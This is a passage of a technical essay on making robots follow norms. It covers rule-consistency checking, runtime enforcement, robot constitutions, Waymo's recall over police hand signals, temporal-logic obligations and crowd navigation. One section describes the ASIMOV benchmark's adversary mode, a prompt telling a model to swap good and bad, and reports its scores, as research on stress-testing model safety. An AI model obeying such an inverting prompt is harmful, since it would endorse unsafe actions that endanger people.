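Someone might also answer, refuse help and then lose consciousness three minutes later. If the robot reads its measures only once after the fall, the repaired rule never requires a call. The developers could add a rule requiring the robot to ask again every minute while the person is still on the floor. They would also need a clinician to judge whether four minutes is an acceptable wait for someone who is unconscious, because a consistency check cannot determine that.

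### What the two checking methods can find

Different tools found the two faults. The tool that found the conflict translates each rule into a process, which describes the sequences of events that the rule allows. An event called a tock marks one unit of time. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence, then compares the rules in pairs. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

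Checking pairs can miss faults that involve three rules. Take some invented rules for the hospital corridor, which has a handrail along one side and ward doors along the other:

- stand still while a patient is within 3.5 m;
- never stand still on the handrail side;
- never stand still on the door side.

The robot can obey any two of these rules by stopping on the door side, stopping on the handrail side, or continuing to move. If the corridor has room for only two lanes, it cannot obey all three rules.

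The other method checks all the rules at once. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) turns them into one logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events satisfies it. The analyst can add concerns, which are outcomes the rules should prevent, and purposes, which the robot must still be able to achieve. To test a concern, the solver looks for a sequence in which the robot obeys every rule but the outcome still happens. If it finds one, the rules are insufficient, and the sequence shows how they fail. To test a purpose, it looks for a sequence in which the robot achieves the purpose without breaking a rule. If none exists, the rules are too restrictive. This test exposed the problem with the unconscious user.

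*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the same tool. It identifies insufficient, over-restrictive and redundant rules, and also distinguishes rules that cause a conflict whenever they are triggered from rules that do so only in certain situations. The fall and fire conflict is of the second kind, which is easier to miss because each rule works most of the time.

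Such faults are common even in rules that experts write. Feng and colleagues report 62 issues in 233 rules from nine case studies, which included care robots and factory robots. Kolyakov and colleagues report 40 issues in 233 rules without explaining the difference. Either way, the tool found roughly one issue for every four to six rules. Some of these were redundancies, which may be harmless in themselves but make the rules harder to review.

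People without a technical background have to understand the results, because deciding which norm should give way is not an engineering question. Kolyakov and colleagues asked a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer to use the old and new versions of the tool to resolve faults. All four worked faster with the new one, which hides irrelevant readings and autocompletes text. But only four people took part, and they used the two versions on different case studies, so the experiment gives little idea of the size of the improvement.

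Both methods examine only what somebody has written down. If nobody had listed helping an unconscious person among the robot's purposes, the solver would have had nothing to test. Hazard analysis can supply the missing statements. An analyst can use STPA to find unsafe commands, such as telling the robot to set off while a patient rests beside it, and write each one as a concern for the solver to check.

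### Building the rules in and verifying the design

In the fourth stage, engineers connect each event and measure in the rules to something in the robot, for example linking `HumanOnFloor` to the output of a fall detector. They train the robot on data that marks which situations comply with the rules and which violate them. They also install guardrails, which are separate software that monitors events and blocks forbidden actions while the robot operates.

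Faults can return at this point. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that prevents an emergency call after a fall unless the user assents or something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. Their description omits the check that the user is responsive, so a robot programmed from it would again leave an unconscious user without help. It also gives the smoke alarm a priority that is not in the printed rules, so a check of those rules would not cover it. An assessor should therefore confirm that the developers checked the same rules that the robot runs.

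The fifth stage tests a model of the robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design in which the engineers had accidentally made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool produced a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the fall rule. The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and goes to fetch the ingredients, and then the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to confirm the user's assent and make the call, so it calls five minutes after the fall, although the limit is four.

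Each action in this sequence is sensible, but the design fails because the delays add up. A test that checked only whether the robot eventually called for help would have passed the design.

Engineers can remove one source of error by generating the robot's code from the verified model, but a real fall detector may still miss someone lying behind a table. `HumanOnFloor` would then never occur, so the robot would do nothing, even though it obeyed every rule.

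### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built enforcement software for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme. One component turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm. A second evaluates the rules to determine the robot's obligations, such as alerting a nurse. A third translates these obligations into tasks, which override the robot's existing plan. The operator can load new rules without changing the rest of the software.

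In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the software always produced the expected obligation. It took 76 milliseconds on average, in which time the corridor robot would travel about 8 cm at full speed. The researchers used a small wheeled robot instead of the humanoid and fed the conditions directly into the software. The tests therefore show that the software applies its rules correctly and quickly, but not that a robot would notice a patient in pain. The measured time also leaves out how long the robot takes to carry out its orders. For example, a robot carrying a pan of boiling water would have to put it down before doing anything else.

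One of the rules shows why the order of defeaters matters. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them;
2. if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do;
3. if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

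In the software, each exception counts only if the ones before it also apply. A patient who completed every repetition but strained a knee would therefore see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They say the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems, and an assessor would need evidence that it does.

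Calinescu and colleagues define defeaters differently, apparently giving priority to the outermost one that is true. Under their definition, the same wording would bring the nurse. The people who approve a rule, the checking tool and the robot all need to use the same definition.

### Rankings, learned norms and constitutions

Designers must settle each conflict between SLEEC rules in advance, whereas a ranked rulebook, developed for driverless cars, lets the robot settle conflicts as they arise. Each rule has a measure of how badly a plan would break it, and the robot compares plans on the most important rule first. Suppose reporting fires ranks above respecting a refusal, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute after the fall. Calling at once would break the refusal rule by three minutes, while waiting for the ban to end would break the smoke rule by one minute. The robot calls at once because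 the smoke rule ranks higher.

A ranking lets the robot act even when it cannot obey every rule, and it makes the priorities public. People still have to agree on the order, and a strict order can produce absurd results. If keeping clear of the handrail ranks above not blocking the corridor, a robot may make everyone wait ten minutes to avoid overlapping the rail area by a centimetre. A ranking would not help the unconscious user either, unless the designers had written a higher rule that requires the call.

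Robots can also learn norms from people's behaviour. This suits norms that people follow but struggle to state, such as how much room to leave when passing a stranger. Learning can also pick up local differences, and Yang and colleagues' crossing game shows that researchers can measure such norms. But a learned norm is hard to inspect, and everyday behaviour contains few examples of what to do when someone falls during a fire. A learned norm also reflects what people do, which may differ from what they think is right.

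Foundation models have made a fourth approach possible, which is to write the norms in ordinary English and let a model interpret them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of rules a constitution and place it at the start of the model's prompt. They generated many of the rules automatically. One model added a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, to a photograph of a home or office. Another model then suggested safe and unsafe instructions for the scene, along with rules against the unsafe ones.

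They also automated the search for exceptions. A language model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For example, a rule against injuring humans might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model changes it to a rule to minimise harm. This resembles adding a defeater, except that no solver checks the result for conflicts.

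To see whether the constitutions helped, Sermanet and colleagues used their ASIMOV benchmark, which includes scenes based on photographs and on hospital injury records. A model reads or sees a scene and judges whether an instruction is undesirable, such as leaving a freshly mopped school hallway without a warning sign. The score is the percentage of judgements that agree with people's. In an additional "adversary" mode, the prompt tells the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

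| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after five rounds of amendment | 83.3% | 53.4% | 68.3% |

Amendment raised the average score for the 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but that average gives normal and adversary modes equal weight. In normal mode, the original 32 rules did worse than no constitution, and the amended ones did only 3.1 percentage points better than none. This comparison is not exact, because without a constitution the model judged whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a slightly different question from whether it broke a rule. Amendment made the Three Laws do worse in both modes. It also made the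 32 rules about 11 times as long. The best-scoring constitution ran to almost 300,000 characters, and few hospital managers would read that much before approving it.

Constitutions can cover situations that nobody foresaw, and anyone can read and edit a short one. They are a good way to give a robot thousands of instructions such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. But nobody can prove that the model will interpret a constitution as intended. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because it classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees. The benchmark also judges one instruction at a time, whereas the fault in ALMI's design appeared only through the combined effect of several minutes of reasonable actions. For a small number of urgent duties with deadlines,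 rules that software can check are safer, and a constitution can supplement them.

### Objections to robots that follow norms

All these methods assume that following norms is good. Some philosophers object that people often follow norms out of habit or fear of disapproval, and that a robot that copies them can spread harm without breaking a rule.

Rules can be biased because the people who write them tend to treat their own customs as universal. A reception robot that asks visitors to uncover their faces, as many European workplaces expect, would single out women who wear a niqab. A majority vote does not solve this, since it lets 51% of users impose their customs on the other 49%. Asking people what they prefer can also mislead, because they may endorse a norm they privately dislike if they believe everyone else supports it.

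Developers can respond by including people from minorities when they draw up the rules, asking them in private, and adding defeaters for the exceptions they raise. They can also separate a norm from its local details. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) writes norms in terms of abstract roles, actions and objects, then specifies what these correspond to in a particular place. In its example, the rules of football stay the same whether the goalposts are real or a pair of trees. A hospital could likewise keep the norm of greeting patients respectfully and let each ward decide what counts as a respectful greeting, but only if the wards agree on the abstract norm.

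Paternalism is harder to avoid, because care often involves protecting people from their own choices. De Sanctis and colleagues describe a robot that refuses food to a patient who asks for it between meals, unless the patient's glucose is low. They list the principles each rule supports and sacrifices, and acknowledge that this one reduces the patient's autonomy and dignity. Patients can use this list to contest specific trade-offs. But the four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics in computing-related fields, and patients might have weighed the principles differently.

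Technical repairs can unintentionally shift that balance. Shortening ALMI's ban on calling from four minutes to one removed the conflict with the smoke rule, but it also reduced how long the robot must respect a user's refusal, even when there is no fire. The repair should therefore also need approval from the stakeholders who wrote the original rule.

Norms also go out of date. In early 2020, a robot's offer to shake hands went from polite to dangerous within weeks. Robots need to adapt quickly enough to stop following outdated norms, but not so quickly that they mistake a few people's rudeness for a new custom. Developers can set dates for reviewing the rules and load new ones without rebuilding the robot, as De Sanctis and colleagues do, but they need to check the rules again after each change because it can introduce new conflicts. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to new norms without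 losing earlier guarantees as an unsolved problem.

Even with its norms removed, a robot would still favour some people over others through its speed and the room it leaves. Robots can also change the norms around them. If patients learn to step aside for a delivery robot because it never slows down, a robot that learns norms from their behaviour will treat stepping aside as the norm. A written rule that the robot gives way to patients would at least let staff notice that practice no longer matches the rule.

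## Keeping a rule in force when its signal is out of sight

A robot with well-written, consistent rules can still cause harm if it stops applying one too early. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer who had stopped it. The car moved off, apparently before anyone had signalled it to go, and collided with another car.

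Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA over the problem on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and so does a second recall, over closed freeway lanes, that Waymo filed the same day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

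### What the car could detect

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* outlines the events in Waymo's filing for the hand-signal recall (26E087). A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May appears to describe the collision in that filing. The month and circumstances match, but the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) omits the day. It places the collision in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 a.m.

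The table compares two rules the car might have followed at each moment:

| Moment | What the car could detect | "Stay stopped while a stop signal is visible" | "Stay stopped until released" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer signals the car to stop | The officer and the signal | Stay | Stay |
| Cross traffic passes in front | Vehicles, but not the officer | No order applies, but traffic is in the way | Stay |
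| The cross traffic clears | A junction that looks empty | Go | Stay |
| Another car, which an officer has directed into the junction, comes out from behind a large obstruction | The other car, once it emerges | Already moving, so brake | Stay |

The Waymo car slowed for the other car, but too late to prevent a collision. The crash report lists a speed of 8 mph (13 km/h) and no injuries, and both cars needed towing.

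The car moved as though its software used the rule about visible signals, but neither account describes the software. In STPA's terms, the car stopped waiting too soon. Waymo wrote in the crash report that the car proceeded "after cross traffic cleared" and didn't mention that an officer had told it to stop. Anyone using such reports to count how often cars disobey officers would have missed this collision.

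Waymo's remedy was a software update, which it began sending to its cars in mid-September and finished sending on 6 November. The fleet therefore drove without it for about four months after the collision. AutoSpies attributes the late publication partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Neither AutoSpies nor The Straits Times explains what a car now does when it loses sight of an officer. It could wait indefinitely, wait for a set time or contact a remote operator. An assessor would need to know which, because each can fail in a different way.

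### A rule that lasts until something happens

The formula for "unless" in the curtain example describes a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators for describing how things change over a sequence of moments. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, a benchmark of whether robot arms act safely throughout a task, use four: "next" (○), "until" (U), "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). With "always" and "until", an engineer can write a rule for the car:

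□(StopSignal → (Stopped U Released))

Whenever someone signals the car to stop, it must remain stopped until someone releases it. A rule about visible signals only, □(SignalVisible → Stopped), would no longer require the car to stay stopped once a lorry blocks its view of the signal.

The ordinary "until" is too strong here, because P U Q is true only if Q eventually happens. An officer might drive away without waving the car on. A car that waited faultlessly would then break the rule through no fault of its own. Software that tried to generate a controller from the rule would also fail, since no controller can make an officer give a signal. The weak form of "until", written W, drops the requirement that Q must happen:

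P W Q means (P U Q) ∨ □P

Either P holds until Q happens, or P holds for ever. The rule the car needed is therefore

□(StopSignal → (Stopped W Released))

This rule allows the car to wait forever, so the designers need a separate rule to get it moving again, such as contacting a remote operator after a minute.

The designers have to decide what the names in the formula mean. A moving car cannot be stationary the instant an officer raises a hand, so a further rule has to cover braking. `Released` must mean a signal to this car, because an officer at the Austin junction was also waving another car in. It should not become true just because the officer lowers an arm. The designers also have to decide whose signals count. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what should happen if the person waving a car through a red light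 is not a police officer.

Once the rule is defined, enforcing it takes very little memory. Huang and colleagues translate each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The stop rule needs only three states: free, held and violated. A stop signal moves the automaton from free to held, and a release moves it back. If the car drives while held, the automaton moves to violated. Losing sight of the officer is not an event in the rule, so it doesn't change the state, however long the officer is out of sight. If the car also logs the event that ended each wait, investigators can later check whether it was really a release.

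Hogan expects companies to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall", but a general rule could cover many of them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). The same formula applies here, except that the release is now that the lights are off and the arm is folded away. It also fits a construction worker with a stop sign, or a nurse who tells the corridor robot to wait until she comes back. Nobody can fix the length of these waits in advance, unlike the limits in ALMI's SLEEC rules.

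### How likely it is that an unseen order still stands

Suppose that officers' orders to stop last 30 seconds on average and end at random, so that an order is equally likely to end in any given second, however long it has already lasted. The chance that an order still stands after the car has lost sight of the officer for t seconds is then

e^(−t/30)

| Time out of sight | Chance that the order still stands |
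|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.90 |
| 10 seconds | 0.72 |
| 30 seconds | 0.37 |
| 60 seconds | 0.14 |
| 138 seconds | 0.01 |

If a car moves off three seconds after a passing lorry blocks its view of the officer, it will be disobeying an order about nine times in ten. The chance that the order still stands has fallen from 1 to 0.90 only because the officer could have ended it unseen during those three seconds. Losing sight of the officer is not evidence that the order has ended, because the lorry blocks the view whether or not the order still stands.

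Software can easily mistake a blocked view of the officer for evidence that nobody is directing traffic. If a lorry blocks the view for three seconds and the car processes ten images a second, it gets 30 images in a row with no officer. These look like overwhelming evidence that the officer is gone, but they all show the same lorry blocking the view.

An empty junction is real evidence, though weak. Suppose the junction looks empty 30% of the time while the order stands, because of gaps in the cross traffic, and 90% of the time after it ends. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the order still stands after three seconds, given that the junction looks empty, is

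(0.90 × 0.3) / (0.90 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.9) = 0.75

The car should therefore still put the chance that it is under orders at three in four. All these inputs are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real values at junctions.

### Obligations that outlast the task

In a home, an earlier action can restrict what a robot should do next even if nobody has given it an order. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary robot called Tony. It is a position paper, so it offers arguments and thought experiments but no new experimental results.

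In one example, Tony wipes up spilt paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted halfway through rinsing it. Later, someone asks Tony to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so Tony's camera cannot show whether any paint is left. If the software recorded the cloth as clean when the rinsing began, or deleted the record when the new task arrived, Tony will wipe paint onto the chair.

In another example, a new task arrives while Tony is still holding a hot drink. Cancelling the delivery does not put the drink down, so Tony must secure it before doing anything else. This differs from the cloth in a way that affects the logic. Tony can obey a ban on using the cloth by doing nothing, so weak "until" is enough. With the drink, weak "until" would let Tony stand there holding it for ever. The stronger rule is better:

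□(HoldingDrink → (¬StartNewTask U DrinkSecured))

It requires Tony to secure the drink eventually. That is reasonable because securing the drink, unlike a release by a police officer, is usually within the robot's control.

To clear a restriction, Tsai and colleagues require a new observation, a valid confirmation or a prediction from a trusted physical model, and it must concern the same object. A completed step in a plan is not enough, because the robot may have rinsed the cloth without getting it clean. If the evidence is missing or out of date, the restriction stays in force while the robot checks again or asks someone. Tony could also use another cloth it knows is clean.

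They propose storing each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for it and the conditions for ending it. For the cloth, such a record might look like this:

```
Restriction:   do not wipe anything with this cloth
Applies to:    cloth 2 (cloth 3 looks similar)
Reason:        wiped up paint at 10:14
Latest event:  rinsing interrupted at 10:17
Ends when:     inspection of the unfolded cloth finds no paint
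```

The robot must retrieve this record even when it is irrelevant to the current task. Tsai and colleagues warn that memory systems designed to help with tasks may summarise or delete a fact once it stops being useful.

They also suggest a test that uses washable paint and replaceable white fabric. The final scene is the same each time, but the cloth's history varies: Tony has verified that it is clean, has stopped halfway through rinsing it, or has only recorded it as clean. The testers measure how much paint reaches the fabric. If the robot behaves the same way in all three cases, it is ignoring the cloth's history.

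Tsai and colleagues argue against relying on greater capability alone to solve these problems, because a robot that reaches the limit of what it can do may fail at its task and still act safely. A robot that cannot deliver a hot drink, for example, may still be able to put it down away from people. This is a persuasive reason to treat an unfinished task as a possible success for safety. It doesn't show that the safeguard has to be a separate component, and they leave open the possibility that better models could learn the same behaviour.

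### Three attempts to give robots this kind of memory

Researchers have built parts of such a memory. As Tsai and colleagues describe it, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) uses temporal logic to track rules while a robot acts, and rejects high-level actions that would break them. The method assumes that the robot's information about the world is correct. Such a monitor could enforce the ban on the painted cloth through any number of new tasks, but it would lift the ban as soon as another component wrongly reported that the cloth was clean.

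Huang and colleagues used SafeManip to test seven robot foundation models in simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. Under one of its rules, a robot that has touched raw food must not touch clean objects until it has sanitised whatever the food contaminated. The models committed between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per contamination. Because the contamination is scripted into the tasks, Huang and colleagues treat this rate as a property of the benchmark, which makes it poor evidence about which model is safest.

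Their results for all the rules together are more informative. In the kitchen tasks, violations per opportunity rose from about 0.03 in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest, and even runs that completed the task contained violations. More successful models were safer in the tabletop tasks but tended to be less safe in the more complex kitchen tasks, although with only five models the kitchen trend was not statistically significant. A developer therefore cannot use a high completion rate as evidence of safety, though the results don't show that capability makes robots dangerous.

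SafeManip reads the positions of objects and the contacts between them directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate both with error-prone sensors, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting loss of reliability in the monitor needs to be measured.

In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed SafeMem, which builds a memory from what the robot's camera has seen. In their example, a robot has to water a plant near a power strip that it saw earlier but that is now out of view. An ordinary planner has the robot pour the water anyway. SafeMem stores objects and the relations between them, such as "near" or "in", and keeps an object in memory after it leaves the camera's view. A language model checks each proposed action against this memory and can prompt the planner for another one.

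In simulated household tasks, SafeMem completed 59% safely, compared with 21% for the same system without the memory. The memory didn't reduce overall completion, which was 79% with it and 75% without. About a quarter of the tasks that SafeMem completed were still unsafe. These figures are averages over four types of hazard, and every score within a type is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that Li and colleagues tested few tasks of each type.

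SafeMem assumes that the robot has already seen the hazard and that nobody has moved it since. It also updates some relations based on what an action should have achieved. For instance, after the robot puts an object into a container, the memory records that the object is inside. Tsai and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because the object may have fallen out. SafeMem also records where things are, but Li and colleagues did not design it to record that the robot has left a cloth half rinsed.

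A developer could feed SafeMem's observations into a temporal-logic monitor, so that the robot remembers both the facts and its obligations. Any mistake in the memory would then affect the monitor, and one false report that the cloth is clean would end the ban.

### Hold, time out or ask

When a robot cannot tell whether a restriction still applies, its designers can make it wait until it is released, proceed after a time limit, or ask a person.

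Holding is the best response for the first few seconds, when an order probably still stands, but the robot can miss the release. In the three-second example, there is a 10% chance that the officer ended the order while out of sight. An officer who sees that the car has not moved will probably wave again. If the officer has left the junction, however, a car with no other way to end its wait would stay there indefinitely and could block an ambulance.

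The designers can reduce this risk by letting the car accept other evidence that it has been released, for example that the officers have left and the traffic lights are working again. But each additional kind of evidence is another way for the car to wrongly conclude that it has been released. For instance, if the car ahead moves off, the officer may have waved on only that car.

A time limit guarantees that the robot will eventually move, but a safe limit may be much longer than designers expect. The car would have to wait 138 seconds, more than four times the length of the average order, for the chance that the order still stands to fall to 1%. The result also depends heavily on rare long orders. If one order in 20 instead belongs to a road closure that lasts ten minutes on average, the chance after 138 seconds is about 5%. Waiting achieves nothing when the reason for a restriction does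 not go away by itself, as with the paint on Tony's folded cloth.

Li and colleagues use chance, rather than elapsed time, to break deadlocks. When SafeMem's checker flags an action, the planner rejects the action with a set probability, η, and otherwise goes ahead. Suppose η is 0.9 and the checker flags every alternative the planner proposes. The chance that the robot carries out a flagged action within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. This may be tolerable when the checker often raises false alarms, but it would be a bad way to treat a police officer's order, because repeated attempts don't make the order less binding.

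Asking a person helps only if that person has better information or the authority to decide. A remote operator using the car's cameras has the same blocked view and may make the same error as the car's software, concluding from the empty junction that the car can go. Many cars may also ask at once, for example when a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights and officers take over the junctions. In a home, the user may be asleep or say yes without looking at the cloth.

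The right choice depends mostly on the problems waiting would cause. Tony can leave the cloth unused for days because there are other cloths. A car in a traffic lane should hold at first, keep looking for the officer, and contact an operator well before it becomes an obstruction. The operator should have to identify evidence of a release, such as an officer's new signal, before telling the car to go. Without such evidence, the car needs a safe fallback, and it may no longer have one if it has waited too long.

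### Consent that lasts for days

Some restrictions last far longer than a traffic officer's order. Suppose a resident lets a home robot into her bedroom on Monday morning to help her dress, but forbids it to film there until Friday morning, when she will reconsider. If the robot's software processes new sensor data every 100 milliseconds, it will run about 3.5 million cycles in those four days.

Even a tiny error rate per cycle is too high over such a period. If each cycle has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly clearing the ban, whether through a software fault or because the robot mistakes a voice on television for hers, the ban has about a 3% chance of lasting until Friday. The software should therefore store her decision once, rather than decide in every cycle whether she has consented. The stored decision should survive a flat battery or a software update, and the software should change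 it only after verifying a specific event.

Permission needs different treatment, because people can change their minds. If the resident says "stop" while the robot is helping her dress, it should respond within a fraction of a second, even if the speech software is only 60% sure of the word, because a mistake would cause only a brief pause. The robot should need much stronger evidence to lift the ban on filming, such as a clear answer to a direct question, because it cannot undo the intrusion.

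The robot must also check who is speaking. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who bars the robot from a room but lets a guest ask it to fetch things from elsewhere. If the guest asks it to enter the barred room, the robot should decline and leave the restriction unchanged. Similarly, a visiting relative should not be able to lift the resident's ban on filming.

Permission can also become outdated without anyone withdrawing it. The resident may hurt her shoulder on Wednesday and no longer want the robot to help with her sleeves. The robot could ask each morning before it begins, which would give her a chance to change her mind without repeated interruptions during the day.

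## Predicting how people will respond to the robot

Even a robot that remembers every order and permission has to get past people who have given it neither. In the corridor, the patient's position in three seconds depends partly on what the robot does in the next second. The robot may stop unnecessarily if its software ignores this effect, but software that relies on it too heavily can drive the robot at someone who is unable to move.

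### The freezing robot problem

Many planners first predict where people will go, assuming that people ignore the robot, and then look for a path that avoids them all. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) pointed out that such a planner finds every path forward unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive movements, a failure they called the freezing robot problem.

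One patient in the corridor is enough to cause it. Suppose she is walking down the middle, and the software's estimate of her sideways speed has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 0.3 m/s. The standard deviation of her predicted sideways position then grows by 0.3 m each second and reaches 0.6 m after two seconds. To be about 95% sure of avoiding her, the planner keeps clear of everything within two standard deviations of her predicted position. That is 1.2 m on each side, which is the full 2.4 m width of the corridor.

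The gap closes even sooner once the planner allows for the robot's width. If the robot and the walking frame are each 0.6 m wide, the free space beside her is 0.9 m, only 0.3 m more than the robot needs. The growing uncertainty uses up that margin in half a second. Because the robot and the patient approach each other at a combined 1.5 m/s, the planner would find a safe way past only once they were within 0.75 m of each other, which is a bad distance at which to start moving.

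Better predictions of each person's path help when people are sparse, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even if its predictions of everyone's paths are exact. Two nurses walking side by side might take up the middle 1.5 m of the corridor, leaving 0.45 m on each side, which is too narrow for the robot however accurate its predictions are. Real nurses would shift over by 15 cm without thinking, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot take this into account.

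Freezing is also a safety problem. A stationary robot can block a bed on its way to an operating theatre, and evasive movements can be worse than stopping. In one of Trautman's trials in a university cafeteria, a robot whose planning did not account for people making room swung so far out of their way that it hit a wall.

### How joint prediction reopens a path

People get through crowds by making room for each other. Joint prediction accounts for this by forecasting the movements of the people and the robot together, so that each forecast depends on the other.

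Trautman's method begins with a probability distribution over the paths each person might take, based on recordings of people walking, and another for the robot. It then multiplies them by a coupling term, c, which is small for any combination in which two paths come too close:

p(all paths together) ∝ c × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

The software draws many combinations at random, weights each one by this formula, and steers the robot along a path based mainly on the combinations with the most weight.

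In a simplified version for the corridor, the patient drifts left with a probability of 25%, stays in the middle with 50% and drifts right with 25%. The robot wants to pass on the right, which works only if she goes left. If the software predicts her movements separately, the chance of a conflict is 75%. Now suppose that the coupling term multiplies the weight of each conflicting combination by 0.05. Her going left keeps its weight of 0.25, while the other two shrink to 0.025 and 0.0125. The chance of a conflict is then

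0.0375 / 0.2875 = 13%

and the path on the right looks usable again.

The whole reduction comes from the factor of 0.05, which represents the assumption that people make room. If the patient is too unsteady to step aside, the factor should be 1 and the chance of a conflict is still 75%. If half the patients on the ward are like her, the average chance is 44%, but the software will report 13% for every patient.

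The robot should therefore find out whether she can move before it relies on her moving. It can keep to its own side, slow down early and watch for a response. If she has not begun to make room by the time the robot needs to brake, the software should assume that she won't. Even when the software correctly predicts that she would give way, the robot should still follow the norm against forcing patients away from the handrail.

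Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The best version, which also modelled where people might be heading, did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities of almost one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Conditions were more favourable than in a hospital because overhead cameras tracked the diners and most of the diners could presumably step aside easily.

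### Robots that learned from simulated crowds

Later researchers had robots learn to move through crowds by trial and error in simulation, instead of writing the coupling term by hand. *Relational Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2019) represents the robot and the people around it as a graph. The software learns to estimate a weight for each link, which describes how much one party affects another.

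*Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) treated interactions between people differently from interactions between a person and the robot. Interactions between people matter because one person may push another into the robot's way. The software also predicted everyone's position over the next five time steps, and training penalised the robot for entering space that someone was about to occupy.

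They ran 500 simulated tests with up to 20 people in a space 12 m square. The table compares their method, using different predictions, with ORCA, an older rule in which each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision:

| Method | Reached the goal | Time spent in people's upcoming paths |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 69% | 19.6% |
| Interaction graph, no prediction | 67% | 16.1% |
| Interaction graph, straight-line prediction | 87% | 7.0% |
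| Interaction graph, learned prediction | 89% | 4.2% |
| Interaction graph, people's true future paths | 90% | 1.7% |

Even simple prediction helped a lot. But giving the robot people's true future paths raised its success rate by only one percentage point over learned prediction, and it still failed one test in ten. This fits Trautman's argument that predicting individuals perfectly is not enough, although the failures may have had other causes.

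On a real robot, the method succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with one to four people, who walked slowly because the robot's top speed was only 0.5 m/s. In the other three, the robot turned too sharply and hit a wall.

The simulated people avoided each other but could not see the robot. Liu and colleagues chose this because a robot trained among people who always give way may learn to force its way through. Zhou and Garcke (2024), in *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs*, kept the robot invisible for the same reason. This discourages aggression, but it brings back the assumption behind the freezing robot problem, that people do not respond to the robot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say that future work needs to include how people and the robot influence each other.

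Researchers in 2026 have begun to vary how people respond to the robot. *HiCrowd* (2026) presents a method in which the robot follows the flow of the crowd, and tests it with both simulated pedestrians who react and recorded ones who do not. The recorded pedestrians also represent people who overlook a small robot. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot among simulated pedestrians who differed in how strongly they responded to it. The software had to learn to cope with these differences from people's positions alone. It navigated more safely than earlier methods in simulation, and the researchers also ran it on a real robot.

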